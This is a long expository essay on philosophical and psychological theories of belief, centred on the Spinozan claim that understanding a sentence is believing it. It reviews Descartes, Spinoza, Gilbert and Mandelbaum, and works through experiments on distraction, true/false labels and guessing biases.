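If representationalism is true, a sincere assertion shows that the speaker's mind contains something from which the sentence follows and that this information can reach her speech. It doesn't show that she had stored the sentence itself, since she may have inferred it from other stored information. It also doesn't show that the information reaches the rest of her mind. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version of representationalism, one fragment of her stored beliefs may control what she says while another controls much of what she does. Silence shows even less, because people often fail to retrieve what they have stored. Someone who can't remember an old friend's name may still pick it out from a list.

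For functionalists, an assertion is one typical effect of a belief, and its value as evidence depends on how often it has other causes. If a neighbour has no reason to mislead and no unusual aims, her saying "the shop closes at six" is good evidence of a state that will also guide when she shops. On an account like Loar's, we would learn more by watching whether she hurries to the shop at ten to six. Psychofunctionalists would also want to know how she came to say it. Someone paid a dollar to praise a boring task may go on to praise it sincerely, but if cognitive dissonance theory is right, her praise is poor evidence of what she believed an hour earlier.

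On Schwitzgebel's account, a sincere assertion shows part of the belief itself, and how much it shows varies from belief to belief. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena involves little more than saying it, thinking it and occasionally drawing a conclusion from it, so a person's assertion is nearly all the evidence needed. Moore and Botterill complain that the stereotype is "thin" in such cases, but its thinness makes assent very informative. A parent who says that her children's happiness matters more than their grades has shown much less, because believing this also involves how she reacts to a bad school report. Schwitzgebel concludes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that questionnaires about such matters capture what people say rather than how they generally act. This conclusion depends on combining dispositionalism with pragmatism about belief, the view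 that full belief requires acting and reacting accordingly, since a dispositionalist who thought that only the disposition to assent mattered could trust the questionnaires.

For Dennett, an assertion is one more piece of behaviour for an observer to fit into a pattern. If Heddy says "There's no hurricane coming" while nailing boards across her windows, an observer will predict her next move better by assuming that she believes one may be coming and has some reason to deny it, perhaps to keep her children calm. When her words fit the rest of her behaviour, the observer can learn details from them that would be impossible to get from her actions alone, such as when she expects the storm and how she heard about it.

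## What is the Spinozan theory that understanding is believing?

According to the Spinozan theory, understanding a sentence already makes people believe it, and any doubts come afterwards and take effort. If Heddy's children hear her say "There's no hurricane coming" and understand her, then on this theory they already believe it. Nearly everyone, whatever their theory of belief, assumes instead that the children can understand her and reserve judgement until they have looked at the sky. The Spinozan theory gets its name from a seventeenth-century disagreement about judgement.

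### Descartes and Spinoza on judgement

In the Fourth Meditation (1641), René Descartes tries to explain why God is not to blame for human error, an argument Steinberg (2023) sets out in *The Affirmative Mind*. Judging involves two faculties. The intellect presents something, for example that the figure across the field is a man, and the will affirms it, denies it or withholds assent. The intellect is very limited but the will is not, so people can affirm things they don't understand well enough. They are responsible for these mistakes because they could have withheld assent.

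Baruch Spinoza rejects nearly all of this in propositions 48 and 49 of Part 2 of his *Ethics* (1677). He denies that the will is a separate faculty. "The will" is only a general term for particular acts of affirming and denying, much as "stone-ness" is for what particular stones have in common. He says each of these acts is the same thing as the idea it belongs to, so a person needs no further act to affirm what she has an idea of.

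One objection is that people often suspend judgement. Spinoza replies that someone who perceived a winged horse and nothing else would take the horse to be there, since she would have no reason to doubt it. People doubt or deny that winged horses exist because they have other ideas that rule the horse out or show that their idea of it is inadequate. Similarly, someone who has learned the sun's true distance is not deceived when it looks close, because her idea of the true distance is stronger.

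Steinberg (2022), in *Spinoza's Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century*, gives a "highly qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether Spinoza held the modern theory. Spinoza does put belief before doubt, but he explains doubt and disbelief by the strength of competing ideas, whereas modern Spinozans explain them by a separate process that takes effort. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, says that modern Spinozans also distinguish conscious from unconscious belief, which Spinoza did not.

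Scholars also disagree about what Spinoza meant by "affirm". Later in the *Ethics* he describes the will as the mind's striving to keep itself in existence, and some interpreters treat the affirmation in every idea as part of this striving. Martin Lin objects that they confuse two different things, since a man can affirm that his coffee cup exists without trying to protect it. Steinberg replies that for Spinoza, the mind's striving consists in taking things to exist. Spinoza counts as a forerunner of the modern theory only if by "affirm" he meant taking something to be true.

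Descartes himself may not have held the Cartesian view. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, reports a suggestion by the historian Alan Nelson that Descartes would withhold assent from the claim that Santa Claus exists by thinking of something incompatible with it, such as an empty North Pole. On this reading, he would believe in Santa Claus until another belief overrode that one, which is close to what Spinoza says about the winged horse. Mandelbaum keeps the label "Cartesian" because most philosophers and cognitive scientists today hold the view, whether or not Descartes did.

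### From Gilbert to Mandelbaum

In *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert turned the old disagreement into two hypotheses about how the mind processes information. On both, people first represent a claim and may then assess it. On the Cartesian hypothesis, they are neutral until they have assessed it. On the Spinozan hypothesis, the mind tags only the claims it has judged false, so it stores a claim it has merely understood in the same way as one it has checked and found true. Similarly, if an archive stamped only its forgeries, readers would take every unstamped document as genuine, including those nobody had examined.

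The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when something interrupts the assessment. Gilbert's general principle was that when a system that works in stages is overloaded, it tends to output the product of an early stage. An interrupted Cartesian mind should therefore be undecided about a claim, while an interrupted Spinozan mind should believe it.

Mandelbaum defends a stronger theory. He thinks it is natural to read Gilbert as describing a rule of thumb, which people could presumably set aside when they knew it didn't apply. Mandelbaum instead holds that the mind is built in such a way that nobody can consider a proposition without believing it. All it takes is "tokening" a truth-apt proposition, which means having a thought that could be true or false active in one's mind, consciously or unconsciously. It makes no difference whether the thought came from perception, conversation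 or imagination. His three main claims contrast with three Cartesian ones:

| | Cartesian theory | Spinozan theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Considering a proposition** | People can consider a proposition before believing it. | People immediately believe any proposition they consider. |
| **Believing and rejecting** | Both use the same mental processes, so distraction should affect them in similar ways. | They use different processes, so distraction can hinder rejecting without hindering believing. |
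| **Effort** | Both are active. | Believing is passive. Rejecting takes effort and can happen only after believing. |

Mandelbaum illustrates the difference in effort by comparing believing to seeing a crossword and rejecting to solving it. Counting backwards from 100 in fives would not stop anyone from seeing the puzzle, but it would make solving it much harder. After automatically believing something, a person may or may not go on to endorse it consciously, which Mandelbaum treats as a separate step.

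In a more recent paper, *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that the mind has no mechanism for coming to believe things. On their view, every thought is believed by default, and only rejection needs a mechanism. They think rejection evolved late because perception is mostly accurate, so animals could safely trust it, and telling truth from falsehood became a serious problem only once communication grew complex.

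Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier disagree, arguing that humans evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that the rejection system supplies this vigilance when it is working, so the two views are compatible. But they quote Mercier as saying that even the mind's quick, unreflective processes tend to reject messages that clash with what a person already believes. If he is right, rejection does not require effortful thought, and the two views conflict.

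### How much belief does understanding produce?

Mandelbaum's theory sounds less extravagant given how little he requires for belief. He holds that belief comes in degrees, and that considering a proposition raises a person's confidence in it at least to the level at which it would generally affect behaviour, given suitable desires. A degree of belief of 0.0001 would be too low, and 0.9 is higher than necessary. He says that where the threshold lies is an open empirical question. So the theory implies that Heddy's children believe that no hurricane is coming strongly enough for the belief to affect what they do, but not that they become convinced of it.

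Mandelbaum prefers to measure these degrees by how much a belief resists contrary evidence, rather than by betting. The difference matters when people have contradictory beliefs. On the betting measure, someone who is 0.7 confident that it will rain should be 0.3 confident that it won't. On Mandelbaum's view, the two beliefs are separate states, each with its own strength, and a person can have both.

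### Denying what one believes

Most people would try to refute the theory by introspection, since they can consider the proposition that dogs are made of paper and feel sure that they don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that they are noticing a judgement. On his account, a person who considers the proposition believes it, rejects it almost at once and judges that dogs are not made of paper. She correctly infers from this judgement that she believes dogs are not made of paper, but she overlooks her much weaker belief that they are.

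Mandelbaum's fuller example is Fred, a skinny man who sees a slight bulge when he looks down and decides that he has a beer gut. His friends tell him he doesn't, and because he trusts them, he sincerely denies having one from then on. Yet he still turns sideways in front of mirrors, buys baggy shirts and hesitates before eating fried chicken. Mandelbaum argues that Fred behaves this way because he believes he has a beer gut. Fred has the thought every time he looks down, which is far more often than his friends reassure him, and the repetition has made the belief strong.

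Fred is imaginary, and his behaviour has other explanations. He could be fully convinced by his friends and still anxious about his figure, just as a nervous passenger grips the armrest of a plane she knows is safe. But the example shows what the theory implies about denials. Fred judges that he has no beer gut, and Mandelbaum holds that nobody can judge something without believing it. Fred's denial therefore reveals that he believes he has no beer gut, but not that he lacks the opposite belief.

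The strong form of the disquotational principle, which infers a lack of belief from a failure to assent, would therefore fail for almost everyone, not only for people in Pierre's position. The weak form, which infers belief from assent, would be true but nearly useless, because anyone who understands "p" would believe that p, even while dissenting from it. Even a liar would believe what she says, at least while saying it. To learn anything from an assertion, a listener would have to find out how strong the speaker's belief is and whether it will last beyond the conversation.

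Questions cause a similar problem. Mandelbaum explains why an arbitrary number can influence people's estimates by supposing that people turn a question containing the number into a statement and believe it. If people generally do this, a researcher who asks "Do dogs carry deadly viruses?" gives her subjects the belief she is asking about.

It is less clear how long a rejected belief survives. Mandelbaum says that further thought changes the relative strengths of the two opposing beliefs. But if rejection weakens the belief in paper dogs until it can no longer affect what anyone does, it falls below his threshold for counting as a belief. A denial made after calm reflection would then be good evidence that the speaker lacks the belief. The theory gives more reason to distrust denials by tired or hurried people, and denials of thoughts that keep coming back, as Fred's does.

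### "Not", "if" and "suppose"

Mandelbaum adds a fourth claim, that negating a thought partly consists in rejecting it. On this view, to understand "Jane didn't kick the ball", a hearer first forms the thought that Jane kicked the ball, believes it and then rejects it. Negative sentences should therefore be harder to process than positive ones, and psychologists have found that they are. But this difficulty alone is not evidence of belief, because a Cartesian can say that the hearer forms the thought without believing it and then applies the "not".

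The fourth claim also raises a problem in Fred's case. Whenever he tells himself that he doesn't have a beer gut, he also thinks that he does, which strengthens the belief he is trying to lose. Mandelbaum answers that the strength of a belief depends on more than how often the thought occurs, but he doesn't specify what else it depends on.

Conditionals seem harder for the theory to explain than negations. Nobody can understand "If the shop closes at six, we should leave now" without understanding "the shop closes at six". If understanding that clause is enough for believing it, the hearer should conclude straight away that it is time to leave. Her belief about the closing time should also persist, because "if", unlike "not", gives her no reason to reject it.

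Mandelbaum could reply that people believe only the whole conditional. But he says that people who hear "John believes that Jesse is not a communist" process "Jesse is a communist" before they apply the "not". He would need to explain why a clause inside a negation counts as a separate thought while a clause inside a conditional doesn't.

Suppositions raise the same difficulty over longer periods. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, counts supposing, imagining and accepting something for the sake of argument as ways of entertaining a proposition. On this view, a mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction, must believe it. She may work with the supposition for an hour, concentrating so hard that she has little effort to spare for rejecting it, yet she never forgets that it is only a supposition. A Spinozan can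 say that a stronger contrary belief keeps the weak one in check, but a belief held in check like this seems to do no more than a supposition would.

Fiction gives the theory more support. Mandelbaum mentions in passing that the theory might explain why people are frightened by films they know to be fictional. If a viewer partly believes that the monster is coming, her fear makes sense. But the theory also implies that a viewer absorbed in the film should find it especially hard to reject that belief, and she still stays in her seat. Bongiorno cites studies in which people changed their beliefs about the real world after reading stories. This fits the theory, but readers may also assume that a novelist has got the facts about hospitals or submarines right.

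### Are these states really beliefs?

A critic could grant that understanding a sentence leaves some trace in the mind but deny that the trace is a belief. The critic might instead call it an "alief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Mandelbaum answers that the trace does most of what functionalists expect of a belief. He considers it essential that a belief combine with desires to cause behaviour and serve as a premise in reasoning. He argues that the trace does both, because when distracted people read crime reports, details they knew to be false influenced the prison sentences they recommended. He doubts that an alief could do this, since it may be no more than a single concept, such as DOG, from which nothing follows.

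This reply works well for the people in that experiment, but less well for the proposition that dogs are made of paper. Someone who used that proposition as a premise would conclude that dogs go soggy in the rain, and hardly anyone who considers it draws that conclusion. Mandelbaum can say that people reject the proposition too quickly, and that they would have drawn the conclusion if something had distracted them. But then most of the beliefs his theory adds are beliefs only because of the effects they would have had. On Schwitzgebel's account, someone with so few of the relevant dispositions would not count as a believer, and on Cohen's, she would lack the feeling that the proposition is true.

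Peters points out that the experiments don't establish that people *always* believe what they consider, because much of the evidence comes from people who are distracted or rushed. Perhaps a person can stay neutral about a statement when she has enough mental resources, and comes to believe it only when she doesn't. She would then behave as the Spinozan theory predicts when distracted, even though understanding the statement had not made her believe it. To defend his strong claim, Mandelbaum needs evidence about people who are neither distracted nor rushed.

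### Delusions

Bongiorno asks what would follow about delusions if the Spinozan theory were true, without trying to show that it is. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Yet many live on friendly terms with the supposed impostor and never search for the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs, because they persist despite contrary evidence, clash with everything else the person thinks and often fail to guide action. Lisa Bortolotti replies that many ordinary beliefs, such as superstitions, are irrational in the same ways. Bongiorno thinks this reply does not explain why beliefs would have these features.

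According to the Spinozan theory, anyone who entertains a proposition believes it. Having a delusion involves entertaining a proposition, so the theory implies that people believe their delusions. This conclusion holds even on rival theories of delusion, such as the view that a deluded person mistakes her imagining for a belief, because imagining something would also make her believe it.

Bongiorno then explains why delusions last. When a man's wife suddenly feels unfamiliar to him, the strange and upsetting experience uses up the effort he would need to reject the thought that she is an impostor. Like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Bongiorno treats beliefs as fragmented, so the delusion can control what the man says while other beliefs control how he treats his wife.

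A doctor who hears a patient say "I am dead" does not develop the same delusion because, according to Bongiorno, the doctor has enough mental resources to reject the thought immediately. Telling the patient that she is alive does little good, because she can believe it while still believing that she is dead, and her abnormal experiences keep bringing the delusional thought back.

A harder problem is why many patients have only one delusion. If the man can't reject the thought about his wife, he should also be unable to reject other absurd thoughts. Bongiorno suggests that the man has the feeling of unfamiliarity only when he sees his wife, and that he is then thinking only about her. This explanation doesn't work for people with Cotard delusion, who are convinced that they are dead, because everything may feel unfamiliar to them all the time. Bongiorno allows that these patients may have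 other bizarre beliefs that don't affect what they say or do.

That last suggestion is hard to test. The short argument also proves less than it seems to, because by the same reasoning the doctor briefly believes that the patient is dead. The claim that delusions are beliefs therefore doesn't distinguish having a delusion from hearing about one. To distinguish them, a Spinozan has to explain why patients fail to reject the thought. A Cartesian could use much of the same explanation, saying that abnormal experiences make it hard to assess a thought properly.

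### Responsibility for belief

Even if believing is a reflex, people can often choose what they are exposed to, for instance by choosing a television channel. Neil Levy and Mandelbaum therefore argue that those who know how belief works must consider the risk of picking up unjustified or immoral beliefs, as they would the risks of any other action. They call the reflex itself arational, and compare it to being hit on the head by a brick and thereby coming to believe that the universe contains only ten planets. It seems unfair to blame the victim for the belief, because no reasoning took place and so none was done badly.

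Peters replies that even on the Spinozan theory, people form some beliefs for reasons, namely when they reject or endorse a claim after thinking about it. He also questions whether the reflex would persist in people who knew about it. Someone who learns she is gullible may form the goal of being less so, and that goal could inhibit the reflex without her noticing. Peters bases this on research in which people showed less automatic stereotyping if experimenters had reminded them of their own past unfairness. He presents this inhibition only as a possibility, but Levy and Mandelbaum's argument assumes it doesn't happen.

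A duty to avoid falsehoods would also be impractical for fact-checkers and historians, who have to read many of them. Asking them to read slowly and carefully would make more sense, since rejecting a claim takes effort. Jurors similarly must listen to both sides. Mandelbaum thinks the theory makes impartial deliberation impossible, so either rationality doesn't require it or people are bound to be irrational. But a juror who initially believes each witness could still reach a fair verdict if she had the time and energy to reject what the evidence didn't support. Porot and Mandelbaum themselves note that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly.

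## Do experiments show that people believe whatever they understand?

According to both the Spinozan and Cartesian theories, people with enough time and energy to think a claim through will believe it if it seems true and reject it if it seems false. Studying such people therefore can't show whether rejecting a claim takes time and effort. To test this, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues interrupted people just as they found out whether a claim was true.

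On the Spinozan theory, only rejecting a claim takes effort, so distraction should make people worse at remembering that a claim was false, but no worse at remembering that a claim was true. On the Cartesian theory, people have to mark true claims as well as false ones, so distraction should make them worse at remembering both.

### Made-up Hopi words

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the prediction on 35 students who thought they were in a study of how travellers pick up a language. The experiment had four steps:

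1. A computer showed each student 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The first noun supposedly came from Hopi, a Native American language, but the experimenters had invented it, so nobody could judge the statement from what she already knew.
2. After a blank screen lasting two or ten seconds, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds. Some statements got no label.
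3. On 4 of the 12 trials that counted, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could.
4. At the end, the computer turned the statements into questions, such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" The student could answer "true", "false", "no information" (she had seen the statement but no label) or "never seen".

The students gave these shares of correct answers:

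| Label | Without the tone | With the tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **True** | 55% | 58% |
| **False** | 55% | 35% |

The tone made students considerably worse at remembering "false" but did not affect their memory for "true", as the Spinozan theory predicts. It also raised the share of false statements that they called true from 21 to 33 per cent, but not the share of true statements that they called false. Students pressed the button slightly later after "false" than after "true" (577 against 537 milliseconds), which would make sense if "false" took more mental work.

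The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because each student saw only two false statements followed by a tone, so the figure of 35 per cent comes from at most 70 answers. The experiment also left out what seems the most direct test of the Spinozan theory, which was to ask at the end about the statements that had appeared without a label. Students had understood these statements and had no way to assess them, so on that theory they should have called them true if asked, even when no tone had sounded.

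### Smiles, glarks and prison sentences

Most of what people hear is true, so the students may have adopted a sensible rule of assuming that a statement is true until they learn otherwise. People should be able to drop such a rule when they know a falsehood is coming. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues showed 20 women videos of smiling men and told them some of the men were really sad. The word "true" or "false" appeared either before or after each smile. On some trials, the women also had to say whether a tone was high or low. This distraction cut correct answers about false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent but left answers about true smiles almost unchanged. Knowing in advance that a smile was false made no detectable difference.

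Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't choose to start out sceptical. But they analysed the answers of only 18 women, each of whom saw just one false smile with both an advance warning and a tone. With so little data, they could have missed a substantial benefit from the warning.

In a third experiment, which had no interruptions, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, for example that it has white fur. They then saw true and false statements about glarks. Sometimes they had to judge whether a statement was true, and sometimes they only had to read it as fast as they could. Students were more likely to call a statement true if they had speed-read it about ten seconds earlier. This lowered their accuracy on false statements from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent and raised it on true statements from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent.

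Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone then looked at what people do with false information, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Their subjects read crime reports and recommended prison sentences. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime more serious in one report, for instance by giving the robber a gun, and less serious in the other. Some readers also had to watch for the number 5 among digits moving across the screen.

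An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives some of the results. Readers with no second task recommended an average of 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime worse and 6.03 when they excused it. Distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. In another experiment, people read about a college student, and time pressure made false information affect how much they liked the student.

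These results are better evidence about belief than those of the Hopi experiment, because the readers used the false details to reach a decision. But a distracted reader might remember that the robber had a gun and forget that the sentence saying so was in red. She must still recommend a prison term and, since crime reports are usually accurate, might reasonably decide to rely on that detail. Her recommendation would then look just like that of someone who had believed it all along.

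### Claims that don't show the effect

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing about what a twyrin is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov suggested in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that statements this uninformative when false are unusual. Someone who hears that "this person is a liberal" is false can think of the person as a conservative, and so doesn't need to remember the original claim and label it false. But someone who hears that "this person drinks tea for breakfast" is false has little to remember except the original claim and the fact that it is false.

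They showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement marked as true or false of that person, and sounded a tone after some of them. When a statement was uninformative if false, like the one about tea, the tone made students worse at remembering that it was false but not at remembering that it was true, as in the Hopi experiment. When a statement was informative if false, the tone did not affect how well they remembered that it was false.

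Their second experiment examined what people have in mind just after reading. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. People recognise a word faster if something they have just read has brought it to mind. Students took 626 milliseconds when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they had not yet been told which. If understanding a statement were enough to believe it, students who had not yet been told should have been about as fast as those who knew it was true.

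Mandelbaum could accept this result, because his theory requires only that understanding a claim produces a weak belief, and being told that the claim is true may strengthen that belief. To rule out even a weak belief, the experimenters needed to show that students recognised "optimist" no faster than they did after an unrelated statement, but the experiment included no unrelated statement. The result is harder to reconcile with Gilbert's version of the theory, which holds that people store a claim they have merely understood in the same way as one they have found to be true.

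Tobias Richter and two colleagues reported in 2009 that distraction produced Gilbert's pattern for claims people knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulphur", but not for claims they knew more about, such as "soft soap is edible". They concluded that people who know enough about a subject check a claim quickly while understanding it. If so, people don't always need a slow second step to reject a falsehood.

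In the preregistered study *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment but varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not extend to implausible statements, which people seemed to store as false from the start. Most everyday claims have some degree of plausibility even when they are new to the hearer, so Gilbert's invented vocabulary may have been a special case.

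This is a serious problem for the claim that people believe everything they understand. It is less clear that people start out disbelieving implausible claims. A student who had forgotten a label might reread the statement during the test, find it unlikely and answer "false". Her answer would then reflect how she guesses, and the "true" answers in Gilbert's experiments may also reflect how students guess.

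### How guessing can look like belief

Chris Street and Alan Kingstone gave people the usual choice between "true" and "false" in one condition and added an "unsure" option in another. Distraction led to more "true" answers only when people had no "unsure" option. The Hopi experiment had four buttons, but none of them meant "I remember the statement and have forgotten the label", so a student in that position had to press something else.

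A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose people always recognise the statements, and that they remember 60 per cent of the labels, whether "true" or "false". When they have forgotten a label they guess, and 70 per cent of their guesses are "true". Distraction then halves their memory for both labels, to 30 per cent, exactly as the Cartesian theory predicts:

| | Correct on true statements | Correct on false statements |
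| --- | --- | --- |
| **No distraction** | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% |
| **Distraction** | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% |

Distraction lowers correct answers by 9 points for true statements and by 21 points for false ones, even though it harms memory for both labels equally. The drops differ because people who forget a label usually guess "true", so their guesses are right for most of the forgotten "true" labels but few of the forgotten "false" ones. An experimenter who looked only at the correct answers would wrongly conclude that distraction mainly harms memory for "false".

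In Gilbert's data, the tone did not reduce correct answers about true statements. Guessing can produce this result too if distraction also makes people guess "true" more often. Suppose half of all guesses are "true" without distraction and five in seven are "true" with it, while the probability of remembering falls from 0.6 to 0.3, as before. Correct answers about true statements then stay at 80 per cent, while correct answers about false statements drop from 80 to 50 per cent.

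Gilbert and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection and gave two replies. First, they had included questions about statements the students had never seen. Students wrongly called 8 per cent of these false and only 3 per cent true, so they didn't seem to favour "true" when guessing. Second, students took no longer to call a false statement true if a tone had followed it, whereas people who are unsure usually hesitate.

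Neither reply settles the matter. Students rarely guessed "true" or "false" about unseen statements because they could press "never seen". But someone who recognises a statement and has forgotten its label knows that the computer once showed her the statement that a twyrin is a doctor, so she may reasonably lean towards "true". People can also guess without hesitating once they have settled on a way of guessing.

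### Separating memory from guessing

Researchers can correct for guessing by also asking people about statements that were new or had no label, because how often people call these true indicates how they guess. In the invented example, an experimenter who knew that 70 per cent of guesses were "true" could calculate how often the distracted group remembered each label. The result would be (0.79 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 0.3 for "true" and (0.51 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.3 for "false", so she would find that distraction had reduced memory for both labels equally, which wasn't visible in the raw percentages. Real analyses also have to allow for people failing to recognise a statement at all. They treat each answer as the end of a branching path in which a person recognises the statement or doesn't, then remembers the label or doesn't, and guesses wherever memory fails. A computer finds the probabilities at each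 fork that best fit everybody's answers.

Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used this method in two experiments published in 2019. In the first, 65 students imagined that they were preparing for a quiz show and read trivia such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain". A label told them whether each statement was true, false or uncertain. While the label was on the screen, students in one group had to press a key in response to a picture of a woman or a boy, who represented a mother or little brother interrupting them. After 20 minutes of Sudoku, all the students took a memory test. The interruptions reduced memory for the label "true" as well as for "false", which supports the Cartesian theory.

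The second experiment used Hopi-style statements with 86 students and replaced the interrupting relatives with phone calls. The raw answers looked like Gilbert's, with fewer correct answers about false statements and no change for true ones. But when Nadarevic and Erdfelder separated memory from guessing, they found that the phone calls had reduced memory for "true" and had no detectable effect on memory for "false". In both experiments, distracted students were more likely to guess "true".

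A purely Cartesian mind should have lost both labels in the second experiment too. Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people choose to store the labels that are useful. Someone learning vocabulary mainly needs the correct translations, while a quiz contestant also benefits from knowing which answers to rule out. They proposed this explanation after the results, so it needs further tests, but it fits what Hasson and colleagues found about informative falsehoods. The estimates also depend on assuming that people guess the same way whichever label they have forgotten.

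Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, asked whether people store labels differently when they expect lies. They showed 208 people 60 claims about made-up brands, such as "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives". A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge because nobody had supposedly checked them. For one group, 36 claims were true and 12 false, and for the other group it was the reverse. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Their estimates of memory and guessing, for claims that people recognised, were as follows:

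| | Most claims true | Most claims false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Remembering "true"** | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| **Remembering "false"** | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| **Remembering "unchecked"** | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| **Guessing "true" rather than "false"** | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Neither group's memory for "true" differed reliably from its memory for "false". The unchecked claims provide stronger evidence, because if people marked only falsehoods, they would remember a claim with a green badge in the same way as a claim that nobody had checked. Instead, they remembered green badges far better than they remembered that a claim had no badge. When they guessed, they leaned towards "true" if most claims had been true and towards "false" if most had been false. Nobody was distracted in this experiment, so it tests what people store, not how they cope with interruptions.

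### A result that partly favours the Spinozans

Most of these experiments used lists of unconnected statements. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) instead used short stories about everyday events, such as friends having dinner. The colour of each sentence showed whether it was true or false. Some readers saw two colours that were easy to tell apart, and others saw two that were almost the same.

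In the first study, 198 people later had to say which sentences they had read. Those who had seen true and false sentences in different colours recognised the true ones more often, so the false labels apparently led them to retain less of what the false sentences said. In the second study, 248 people had to say whether each sentence had been true, false or absent from the story. When they made errors, they mistook false sentences for true ones much more often than the reverse, and with more confidence. A Spinozan would expect both of these findings.

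Similar colours, however, made people forget more sentences of both kinds without making them confuse the labels more often. Antes and colleagues consider this result closer to the Cartesian theory, but conclude that neither theory fully explains their results. They also acknowledge that they did not separate memory from guessing. This matters a lot here because 30 of the 40 sentences that counted in each story were true. A reader who had forgotten a sentence's colour would have done well to guess "true", and Nadarevic and Bell's results show that people readily learn such odds.

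### Repeated and easily read statements

People tend to judge a statement to be truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This fits Mandelbaum's view that a belief grows stronger each time the thought occurs, as Fred's belief about his beer gut supposedly does. But a well-known rival explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth.

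Experiments that change how easy a statement is to read, without repeating it, support the rival explanation. Antes and colleagues describe a study by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz in which people saw each statement once, in print that was either easy or hard to see against the background. People judged the clear statements true more often than chance, regardless of whether they were true, but didn't do so for the faint ones. Christian Unkelbach later trained people on statements that were more likely to be false when the print was clear, and afterwards they judged clear statements *false* more often. People presumably understood the statements equally well before and after the training, so understanding alone can't explain why their judgements reversed.

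A Spinozan can reply that people believe each statement on reading it and that ease affects only their later assessment. That fits the results, but then the illusory truth effect is no longer evidence that understanding produces belief. The glark results have the same weakness as evidence, because a student who has just speed-read "Glarks have brown fur" finds it familiar ten seconds later and may take this familiarity as a sign that it is true. Gilbert and colleagues argue that having seen a false statement before can't be what misled students, since those who had *judged* it did better when they saw it again. But those students could also remember their earlier answer, which may have outweighed the familiarity.

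Fact-checkers' labels can have a similar effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting a "False" stamp on some news headlines made people rate the unstamped ones as more accurate, including those that were false. Readers may have assumed that somebody had checked the unstamped headlines too. That explanation is simpler than Gilbert's view that the mind treats anything unmarked as true, although the result fits both.

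### Is remembering a label the same as believing?

Participants in Nadarevic and Bell's experiment had to remember which badge had appeared with a claim. They could do this without believing anything about Gaton jam, which doesn't exist. Antes and colleagues likewise asked people which details of an invented story had been in which colour. Such answers show what people believe about the experiment, for example that a certain sentence had a green badge, but not whether they believe the sentence.

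People's memory of how a statement was labeled can differ from what they believe about it. A man may remember that his newspaper retracted a story and still believe it because he thinks the editor gave in to pressure. His wife may have forgotten the retraction but disbelieve the story because it never made sense to her. Using the labels they remember to measure their beliefs would give the wrong result for both of them.

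This gives defenders of the Spinozan theory a reply to their critics. Memory for "true" labels doesn't refute the theory, because a mind that needed no mark to believe a claim could still remember a green badge, just as it might remember a green hat. But the reply also removes most of the theory's original support, since Gilbert and colleagues inferred what students believed about twyrins largely from which labels they got right.

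Defenders can answer Street and Kingstone similarly. Mandelbaum distinguishes believing a claim from consciously endorsing it, so someone who weakly believes a claim might honestly press "unsure". But if so, pressing "true" isn't straightforward evidence of automatic belief either, because it could also come from a later judgement or a guess.

Another difficulty is that the Spinozan theory concerns what happens the moment someone understands a sentence, but memory tests come minutes later. In the Hopi experiment, students looked at each statement for eight seconds and then waited at least two more seconds before they saw a label. According to the theory, they believed the whole time that a twyrin was a doctor, though they knew the computer might be about to tell them otherwise. Nobody measured what they thought while they waited. Hasson and colleagues came closest to measuring belief at the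 moment of understanding with their word task, but even their students had four seconds to think about a statement first.

Gilbert and colleagues also appeal to older evidence that people confirm true statements faster than they reject false ones. One would expect this if people first treated every statement as true and then had to change their judgement of the false ones. Hasson and colleagues reply that people have more practice with true statements and that false ones tend to be grammatically more complex. Gilbert and colleagues also compare hearing a claim with seeing an object. A driver who sees oil on a desert road reacts before realising that it is a mirage. The comparison is suggestive, but it assumes that people take in sentences as they take in scenes, which is part of what the experiments were supposed to establish.

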